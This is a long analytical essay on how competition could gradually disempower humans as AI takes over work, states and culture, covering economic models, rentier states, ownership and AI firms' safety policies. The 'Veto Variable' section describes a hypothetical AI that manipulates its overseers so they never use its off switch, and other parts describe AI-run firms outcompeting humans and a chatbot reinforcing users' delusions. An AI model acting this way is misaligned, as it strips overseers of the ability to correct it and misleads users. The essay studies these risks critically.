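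The argument depends mostly on the second claim. If voting and spending are enough to keep institutions serving people's interests, people could stop working and still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much the need for human participation has mattered, because nobody has seen a society without it.

Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and workers receive about 60 per cent of output as pay. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence as customers. They also lose the power to strike, or to put pressure on a disreputable company by refusing to work there.

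Companies would have several reasons to hand decisions to AI systems. They can copy an AI system in moments, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for people, but few equivalent rules cover AI. Expecting automation could also hasten it, because students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill that AI may soon have. People may therefore become less competitive before the AI arrives.

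The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but AI systems direct more and more of the economy towards goals that mean nothing to people. Disempowerment would be absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. Both outcomes depend on people not keeping enough influence as owners or through redistribution.

States have depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed governments to give citizens more of a say. A state that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. AI could generate the tax revenue and do the work of officials and police, and it would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd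 unless someone had designed it to.

The nearest real test is the rentier state, a country whose government relies on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Such governments can often ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This supports the claim that a government's dependence on its citizens matters, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison could also understate the effect of AI, because every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials.

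Culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art, has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited the harm ideas can do. AI systems could create and spread ideas without that limit, and faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

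Competition is harder to identify in culture and social life than in business or war, since a person doesn't lose money by reading only human novelists. The pressure to use AI would come from other people's habits. If friends, colleagues and public debate all rely on AI, someone who avoids it loses touch with them. People may also prefer AI because it is more patient than most human friends.

### How one loss leads to another

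Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of these systems influences the others, so people may not be able to rely on one to correct another, such as by electing a government to protect jobs. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can do the same to win looser rules, which let it replace more workers. Those workers then have less money and bargaining power to oppose it.

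A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on the state instead of employers, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulation by AI, it gains power over what they read. If citizens get more direct power over the state, anyone who can manipulate citizens also gains power.

These examples show that a remedy can fail, but not that remedies usually do. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and raised tobacco taxes, against the wishes of a rich industry. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers. That is a fair point, but voters' dislike of smoking probably mattered too, and we cannot tell from the history of tobacco how much each contributed.

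### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote a story about how the economic part of this shift might go. In it, technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. The software works so well that managers let it run their departments, and companies that refuse it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade mainly with each other, because they close deals faster than less automated ones. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

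The companies in the web stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they would need to follow what is happening. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it almost impossible to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they already depend on those companies to survive. The web keeps using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

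Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the banking version, countries with loose rules attract the new companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Correcting one company or one AI system would therefore achieve little, so he recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making sure that each system has suitable goals.

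The story does not fully isolate the effect of competition. The companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, so the AI is already misaligned. If every system did what its company's shareholders wanted, the shareholders could presumably instruct it to keep the air breathable.

This could also happen with obedient AI, but the outcome would be milder. Each board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because meetings slow the company down. The system would obey, and the board would know less and less about what the system was doing. Shareholders could lose influence this way, but for everyone to die, the companies would also have to fail to protect resources they all share. Such failures are fairly common, because a company that pays to keep a river clean bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

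### Layoffs that hurt the firms that make them

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas apply the same reasoning to automation. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces sales for every firm that sells to them.

Suppose that automating a job saves a firm 30 in costs but reduces profits across its market by 50, because the laid-off worker buys less. A firm that has the market to itself would lose 20 by automating, so it keeps the worker. If ten equal firms share the market, a firm that automates a job bears only 5 of the loss and gains 25, so it automates. But the other nine firms have the same incentive. When all ten automate a job, each saves 30 but loses 50, because it bears a share of the loss from every firm's automation.

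| Equal firms in the market | Gain to one firm from automating a job, whatever the others do | Result for each firm if all automate one job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | +5 | −20 |
| 10 | +25 | −20 |
| 100 | +29.5 | −20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: if one of the ten firms holds back while the rest automate, it loses 45 instead of 20.

In the paper's notation, a worker costs w and the AI that replaces them costs c, so automating a job saves s = w − c. A laid-off worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales. If the industry has N equal firms, each loses only ℓ/N of those sales per job it automates, so it starts to automate when s is greater than ℓ/N. The illustration fits a wage of 100, AI that costs 70,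 and laid-off workers who find no other income and used to spend half their wages on the industry's products.

The full model adds a cost of fitting AI into the business, and k sets how quickly that cost rises as a firm automates more of its work. Each firm then automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. (Both shares are limited to between 0 and 1.) With seven firms, w and k at 1, c at 0.3, λ at 0.5 and η at 0.3, each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, when 35 per cent would be best for them together. Because of the extra automation, the firms lose almost three quarters of what automation could have added to their profits, and workers are worse off too.

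The gap grows with the number of competitors. A tax on each automated job can close it by charging a firm for the sales its rivals lose. In the ten-firm illustration, the tax would be 45, and automating a job would then cost a firm 20, the same as for a firm with no rivals. A universal basic income, paid to everyone equally, would help people who lost their jobs but would not change firms' incentive to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms could solve the problem by agreement, because they cannot easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, and layoffs are hard to reverse.

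These results come from a simplified economy in which identical firms sell in one industry and all decide once, at the same time, how much to automate. In the basic model, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If wages fall as firms lay people off, or if owners spend more, the gap narrows but generally does not close. If laid-off workers move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to better-paid jobs eventually, but point out that the workers who lost their jobs usually suffered large and lasting losses.

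The value of λ matters a great deal. Truck drivers spend very little of their pay on freight, so even a freight company with no rivals would have little reason to keep its drivers to protect its sales. Workers would spend half their income on one "industry" only if it included much of what they buy, and the competing firms would then be most of the employers in a country.

Very cheap AI can also remove the trap for owners. If the AI in the illustration cost 20 instead of 70, automating a job would save 80 and destroy 50, so all ten firms would gain 30 each by automating together. The owners would then want the layoffs even without competition, though workers would still lose. The paper's case for a trap that harms both owners and workers is therefore strongest while AI is only moderately cheaper than people or is costly to fit into a business.

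In the model, firms replace more people than they would jointly choose to, even though every firm foresees the consequences. This gives the competition argument a worked example, but the model is about profits and jobs and does not include anyone's influence over the future.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has yet measured how much control people have lost to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. Only labour's share has a long record. In the United States, it had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century when they wrote in January 2025.

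That stability is only mildly reassuring, because good wages now could still be followed by very low ones. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise early in automation, because people who still do what AI cannot are more valuable for a while, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

Although layoffs are easier to count, they are harder to interpret. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, and that AI was a stated cause in more than half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But executives may prefer crediting AI to admitting they hired too many people, and layoffs do not show who now makes the decisions.

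The largest study of how people defer to AI concerns private life more than business. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations in which the chatbot could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with its own, or lead them to act against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe", so that researchers did not have to read people's private messages.

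Severe cases were rare. The chatbot risked seriously distorting someone's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe cases of the other two dangers were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In some cases, the chatbot agreed with people who believed that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. In others, people asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's messages word for word.

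These rates measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a person had actually adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a person had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people later wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The true figures may be higher, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to say so.

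The AI's ratings are approximate. They were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a case rated "moderate" could easily be "mild".

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the chatbot had changed or because different people were sending ratings.

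Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains its chatbot to win approval could therefore end up encouraging people to defer to it, and a competitor that discourages deference might please its users less.

However, the study is only indirect evidence about gradual disempowerment, even though two of its four authors also helped write the paper that introduced the idea. It counts handing over a decision as a problem only if the decision involves the person's values. An engineer who lets Claude write an entire program would usually count as "none", even though competition rewards that kind of delegation. The study also leaves out the automated systems that companies run without a person in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that people who work with AI might produce work that reflects their values less faithfully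 and still outcompete people who work alone.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In Jedlička's reading, these accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that real people would form movements and counter-movements, countries with different political systems would adopt AI at different speeds, and some people would reject AI simply because they felt pushed to use it.

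The expectation of very powerful AI could also cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists. The future could then branch or reverse in ways that no one would predict by extending present trends.

Jedlička's objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and they propose limits on AI ownership, taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight. They expect such measures to work poorly if only some countries adopt them, since the most powerful economies might then be those where people had given up the most control. They also explain why opposition may be weak. Unions lose their leverage once employers no longer need workers, a state with advanced AI could predict and stop unrest, and its influence over culture could make it harder for people to organise. But these obstacles grow as AI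 takes over more of the work, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early period, when resistance is most likely to succeed but the harm is still hard to see.

Stronger social reactions would not necessarily improve the outcome. Some of the mechanisms on Jedlička's list, such as emotional attachment to AI and the difficulty of abandoning a system once everyone uses it, would speed up delegation. A conflict over AI could also end with a government that relies on automated police.

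### Would slow adoption protect people?

Another objection is that AI will transform society, but not quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace more than progress in AI will. It treats existing institutions as a source of stability, but says they need serious reform. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had made a longer case, arguing that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Its examples include a tool for predicting sepsis that performed much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

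Defenders of the competition argument can reply that if people are the bottleneck, whoever removes them gains an advantage. An established broker may take years to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures, but a new one doesn't have to do either. This reply works best where a company controls the whole process. A drug company can automate its laboratory but must still wait for patients to complete a trial, and a bank cannot speed up a court's ruling.

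The pace also depends on how large an advantage firms gain by letting AI decide. If these firms begin with 1 per cent of a market and grow 10 per cent a year relative to the others, they need about 48 years to reach half of it. At 50 per cent a year, they need about 11. Kapoor and colleagues could be right about hospitals and wrong about freight, and an average across the economy would hide the difference.

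Slow adoption would give people time to find out which decisions they can safely delegate, and to change course while they still have the staff and skills to do so. But competition would still push them to delegate more. In medicine, much of the delay comes from rules that every hospital and manufacturer must follow. Those rules protect patients because no competitor can gain an advantage by ignoring them, so medicine's slow adoption doesn't show what would happen if development went on unchecked.

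## Could people keep their influence through property, votes and AI that serves them?

Even slow adoption could end with AI doing nearly all the work. In that case, people could no longer live on wages or apply pressure by striking, but they could still own property, vote and use AI systems that do what they ask. If any of these is enough to make large-scale outcomes follow people's choices, the last premise of the competition argument is false.

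### Losing influence while growing richer

Suppose people begin with all of an economy's income. If their total income grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold, they end with 1 per cent of the income. They are richer, but they no longer decide how the other 99 per cent is used. This is relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art, and stronger ties between tribes, but remain marginal in the countries where they live.

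A shrinking share can also lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure basic needs, even if their incomes never fall. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that people's ability to buy many things depends only on their own income, but that richer buyers can outbid them for things in limited supply, such as property with a sea view. Farmland is limited too, so people with ten times their present income might struggle to buy food if AI-run companies could pay a hundred times today's price for the land.

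That danger may be distant. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, with few signs of a rise. They think this share could stay low for a long time, and would approach 100 per cent only once solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

### Living on capital

Hanson thinks people could live comfortably as a retired class. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among robots far more capable than people to retiring in another country. Retirees don't need the inhabitants to want their skills or share their values, but they do need them to respect property. Hanson argues that if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, people's earlier investments should buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

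*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that, at first glance, anyone strong enough to take people's property will do so if it is worth more to them, minus what they would lose by stealing it, than whatever its owners would produce with it. Advanced AI would make far better use of most property, so only the losses from stealing could protect people. A law that AI systems also relied on for their own dealings might make those losses large, because each system would have reason to fear being robbed next.

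But powerful groups have often kept the peace among themselves while taking a weaker group's property by legal means. After passing a law in 1887, the United States divided tribal land into private plots and sold much of what was left over. Native Americans' holdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to 48 million in 1934, without making other Americans' property less secure. Hanson's argument therefore works only if AI systems could not rewrite the law against people without endangering their own property. Even then, the retired people he describes would be safe from absolute disempowerment but would not direct anything, so he largely accepts relative disempowerment.

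The economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel expect some people to keep much more. Today, extra machines are of little use without people to operate them, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise, which limits inequality. Once machines no longer need people to operate them, capital stays productive however much of it there is, and nearly all income goes to its owners. Those who start richest, save most and judge risks best would own a larger share each year, until they or their heirs owned almost everything.

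Most people would start with very little property. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth once their debts are counted. The poorer half hold around half of their assets in homes, and robots would not make a cheap house in Kansas City more productive. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour.

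So ownership alone would at best preserve the influence of a small minority. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates this conclusion from their claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero. Someone can accept that machines will replace workers and still doubt that only such a tax would help, because whether it is the only remedy also depends on how much investors' returns differ and who ends up bearing the tax.

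### What happened to the landowners

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that humanity would stay in charge even if people owned everything at first. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocracies held most of the capital and controlled the governments. Factories, canals and railways required huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to profit, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players at best.

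In Millidge's explanation, landlords could charge tenants nearly all of the surplus from farming because they knew roughly what a field would yield. They did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so industrialists kept much of the profit. Many industrialists also began with a small loan and expanded from their own earnings, which gave outside investors few chances to buy in. Index funds have a similar weakness today, because they hold established companies and miss most start-ups. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital from profits that human investors fail to capture.

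The comparison has an important gap, because the industrialists were free people who could keep what they earned. Trammell and Patel argue that AI entrepreneurs would themselves be capital, which people own and can leave to their children, so new fortunes would stop displacing old ones. Someone who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on their essay that AI systems are more likely to end up owning the capital, since they will understand new investments better than people do. But an AI benefits from knowing more than its owner only if it wants something the owner does not. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct reason to build agents that work for themselves, and expects such agents to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy.

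A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest. Humanity isn't either, which may help Millidge's case. If AI agents worked better when they could keep a little of what they earned, an investor who allowed it would do well, and others would face pressure to do the same. Each investor could gain even as humanity's share of the total fell.

### How quickly a share can shrink

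Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth, and AI-run firms that belong to no person hold the other 1 per cent. Both earn the same yearly return, r. The firms reinvest everything, while people spend a share c of their returns. Each year the firms' wealth grows by a factor of 1 + r, and people's wealth by a factor of only 1 + r(1 − c).

| Yearly return | Share of returns people spend | Years until the firms own half of all wealth | People's wealth by then, compared with the start |
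|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 99 | 124 times as much |
| 10% | 90% | 54 | 1.7 times as much |
| 30% | 50% | 37 | 188 times as much |
| 100% | 50% | 16 | 650 times as much |

In every row, people grow richer while their share falls from 99 to 50 per cent, and it keeps falling after that. Faster growth makes people richer sooner but gives them less time to notice the change and respond.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that people's spending keeps pace with their wealth. Suppose the return is 10 per cent and people spend half of their returns in the first year, then the same amount every year afterwards. Their spending soon becomes tiny compared with their wealth, and their share of all wealth settles at about 98 per cent. If they raise their spending by 3 per cent a year, they still keep about 97 per cent. So people could keep nearly all the wealth if they were willing to spend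 a smaller and smaller fraction of it. Some would do this and others would not, which is why Trammell and Patel expect the most patient savers to end up with most of the wealth.

Profits that go to independent AI-run firms reduce the human share just as spending does. Millidge calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" to keep ownership of a growing economy unless the existing owners capture all the new value. That is correct over an unlimited time, but how fast the human share falls depends on how much of the profit people lose. If everyone earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests all of it, losing 1 per cent of their returns to these firms would halve people's share in about 760 years, while losing 50 per cent would halve it in about 15. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, as they did during the Industrial Revolution.

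None of this happens if every firm has human owners, because reinvested profits then belong to people too.

### Companies run by AI

Lawmakers could require companies run by AI to have human owners. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate. The purpose is accountability. A court could trace harm to a human owner, and the AI managers would have a reason to obey the law, because fines would use up money they needed for their goals.

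People would still legally own all the wealth, but they would have much less control over its use. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to eventually pursue the goals of its top AI managers. Those managers would protect the company's money and computing power from AI systems with other goals, and companies without this protection would run out of resources and disappear. A manager that needs money for its own goals has little reason to pay dividends. The owners could replace it, but Millidge points out that shareholders already struggle to control managers, who know the business far better and care about it more than an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies.

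Some laws require a person to be in charge. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, allows only human directors. But a human director can approve whatever an AI system recommends, as the cautious freight broker's employees came to do. And if another state attracted companies by allowing AI directors, Delaware would have a reason to change its law.

Owners also compete with one another. An investor who insists on reviewing an AI manager's decisions, or who asks it to keep a less profitable factory open for the sake of the town, earns less than one who leaves the AI alone. Over time, people who don't interfere end up with more of the wealth, so people could own everything and still have little control.

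### A state that does not need its citizens

Voters could tell a government to tax AI companies and limit what they do. Trammell and Patel think this should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments let people keep large earnings partly to encourage work and enterprise, and that reason disappears if AI provides both. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

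Few pensioners work or serve in the army, yet they have enough political influence that politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. But those states still need other citizens to work and fight, and it is hard to know how pensioners would fare in a state that needed no one to do either.

Kulveit and colleagues think people would fare badly under a state that no longer depended on them, since it would have less reason to listen to them. Today even a democratic state can collect taxes and keep order only because most people comply willingly. Depending on its people can also change a government that does not hold free elections. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in schooling and the rule of law helped turn both into democracies within about two generations.

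Countries that live largely on oil or minerals, and so depend less on their citizens, have a mixed record of sharing wealth and power with them. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after oil companies found large fields there in the 1990s. But most of its people stayed poor, and the president, who seized power in 1979, was still in office nearly thirty years after the oil boom began. Saudi Arabia's royal family shares much more of its oil money with citizens but does not let them elect a national government. Kuwait has an elected parliament, which its emirs have suspended three times, most recently in 2024.

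Norway, already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, put much of the revenue into a public fund that now owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so even Norwegians who can't afford shares have a stake in capital. Botswana found diamonds soon after it became independent in 1966 and went on holding competitive elections. The party that had governed since independence lost the 2024 election and gave up power. But a country that starts as a democracy may not remain one. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and he and his successor dismantled its democracy, helped for years by high oil prices.

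These cases suggest that a windfall's effect on a country's politics depends partly on who controls the money when it arrives. This is a reason to settle, while governments still need people, who will control AI revenue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason in *Machine intelligence and capital*. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but he thinks there is a good chance that the distribution soon after human-level AI arrives will matter for a very long time.

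However, Norway is only weak evidence about a state that needs nobody, since most adults there work and pay substantial taxes. Qatar is closer to a state that can do without its citizens' labour, since foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce. Its citizens are among the richest people in the world but have little say in how the country is run, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of relative disempowerment. Yet the foreign workers, on whom Qatar's economy depends, have even less influence. Workers who are needed as a group have little power if employers can replace any one of them and the law stops them from organising.

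The blog No Set Gauge, which *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes, also uses Norway to describe the best case, a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway" where everyone has a high standard of living but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that the powerful in such a society would have less incentive to care about everyone else, which would make a gradual catastrophe more likely.

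Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens could keep some bargaining power even if nobody needed their work, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. If AI enabled many people to make biological weapons, for example, governments would have a reason to keep them content. Trammell and Patel hope for a milder form of this power that society would maintain on purpose, as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that a disease threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its population might also prefer to shrink or confine it. This answer is convincing. Such threats also give influence to whoever is most willing to carry them out, which is rarely the public as a whole.

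Elections could also continue without deciding much. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If the law becomes too complex for people to understand, voters can still replace the politicians but may not be able to tell whether the new ones have changed anything.

Even a government that answers fully to its voters has to compete with other governments for capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax on capital. The investor keeps the existing factories in both countries but builds every new one in the country with the lower tax. Trammell and Patel calculate that, at a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this takes no more than a year. Today, larger countries can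 put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is small. If capital could produce growth without workers, a haven might outgrow the rest of the world and become strong enough to threaten any country that tried to pressure it. Unless enough countries agreed on a common tax, a democracy could then lose its power to tax AI even if its own institutions worked perfectly.

### Copying a rival's strategy

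People could deal better with all this if they had AI that reliably did what they wanted and was as capable as anyone else's. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano set out why such AI might be enough for people to keep their influence. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. In these games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

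Christiano's assumption is that, whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources and aligned AI can use an equivalent one. If so, people who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, while misaligned AI has 1 per cent, should expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence. They could delegate nearly every decision about how to compete to their AI and still control the outcome. It could accumulate money, energy and computing power, keep them safe, and let them decide later how to use those resources.

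The assumption fails if making AI safe leaves it less effective than its rivals. If people's AI earned 9 per cent a year and the misaligned AI earned 10 per cent, the misaligned AI would need about 500 years to raise its share from 1 per cent to half. With returns of 90 and 100 per cent, it would need about 90 years.

People also have to use their AI well. Some may hand their resources to a system that seems useful but is misaligned, and others may care little about the distant future and leave it to those who care more. Owners who insist on understanding every move their AI makes cannot copy strategies that no human could understand, which limits how well they can compete with rivals that nobody oversees. If they drop that requirement, they have to trust the AI to know what they would want.

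People also need food and clean air, so an opponent can threaten them in ways that do not work against software. They may be easier to persuade too, and a rival that can change what people want does not need to take their resources. Finally, the assumption is about people as a group. Each person's AI would start with that person's resources, so someone who owned nothing would have little to compete with, however loyal their AI was.

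### Values that cost something to hold

Even perfectly aligned AI might be outcompeted because of the values it is aligned to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a talk, *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He distinguishes work from the values that direct it and from the things people value. Parents who hire a guard for their children do not do the guarding, but their values still direct it. In the same way, people's values could remain competitive after their labour no longer is.

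Those values may put people at a disadvantage. Someone who refuses to lie or steal has fewer ways to win than someone who will do either. Protecting fragile human bodies and stopping to consider whether a plan is wrong both take resources that a rival can use to grow. In such cases, people could copy a rival's strategy only by giving up the values they wanted to protect by winning.

A common reply is that aligned AI would see this coming, warn people and help them agree on something better. Carlsmith accepts much of this for cases where competition leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race both sides would rather avoid. He also sees at least some hope that better technology will make coordination easier. Trammell and Patel mention AI that could detect cheating quickly and make promises binding, though they call the hope tenuous. A warning alone would not have saved the cautious freight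 broker, because its managers already understood what was happening. They needed assurance that every other broker would also keep people in the decisions, and AI could help check that.

But such an agreement works only if the rivals would also prefer it. Carlsmith imagines competitors that want only to grow and consume, which he compares to locusts. In a race to settle the universe, such a competitor might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse, and would fall behind. Two ordinary rivals could agree not to waste galaxies, but the locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn resources.

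The example is extreme, and its importance depends partly on how easy it is to defend territory in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose around 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith adds that a world of locusts might be less empty than it sounds, since its inhabitants would have to be highly intelligent and might well be conscious.

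A milder and more immediate case is a company whose AI manager aims only for growth. This is a small step in the same direction, and it gives the company an advantage over one that also tries to treat its town well. Carlsmith thinks selection could favour each further step. He sees no remedy except to stop such competitors from arising or growing powerful, which also alarms him because an authority strong enough to do that could become a tyranny or halt all progress. Aligned AI could help people enforce such a limit, but they would have to choose it while they were still strong enough to impose it.

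### Human welfare without a human veto

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that people could lose the power to overrule AI even without competition. It considers a single AI whose designers have correctly specified its goal of human welfare. A few operators and officials can switch it off or change its goal. They might do so for reasons that have little to do with welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure, so the AI can expect to do more for human welfare if they never use this power.

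The AI would not kill humanity, because that would defeat its own goal. But it could make itself indispensable, or influence its overseers until they no longer wanted to intervene, so they would still have an off switch but never use it. Suppose the AI's goal is the total welfare of a billion people, and manipulating a thousand overseers would destroy all their welfare. The total would fall by one part in a million, so the AI would gain if manipulation took little effort and raised its expected success by more than that.

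The argument applies only to an AI that regards its goal as settled and does not expect overseers to correct its mistakes. An AI that was unsure what people wanted, or thought it might make mistakes, would have a reason to keep its overseers independent. The danger also disappears if the goal includes an absolute rule against manipulation, or if it counts living under unaccountable power as a harm to everyone. Clark accepts that nobody has established how common AI with settled goals is or will be.

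An AI that does what people want also differs from one that pursues their welfare. If people want to be able to overrule it, an aligned AI should protect that ability, including from its own influence over what they want. Its designers would have to make this part of its task, because the AI could otherwise satisfy people by changing what they want. The problem arises even with Clark's AI, which has no rivals, so slowing or ending the race would not remove it, though it would give designers more time to solve it.

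## Has competition overridden caution at AI companies so far?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. That September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for several days, although no law or agreement made its rivals stop too. Anthropic's decision supports the third premise of the competition argument, that no one can hold back alone without falling behind, while OpenAI's pause seems to count against it.

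### What the companies promise

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Early frameworks often included a promise to halt development under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions among the features the companies' frameworks shared.

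Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, was unusually direct about pausing. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Later versions kept this promise but became easier to comply with. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between full assessments of its models from three months to as much as six. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it decided that the model's security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Neither change is clear evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic gave technical reasons for both. For example, it said that frequent testing had left teams too little time to test well.

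The February 2026 change is a much clearer case, because Anthropic itself blamed competition. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor relayed an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

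Some promises remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

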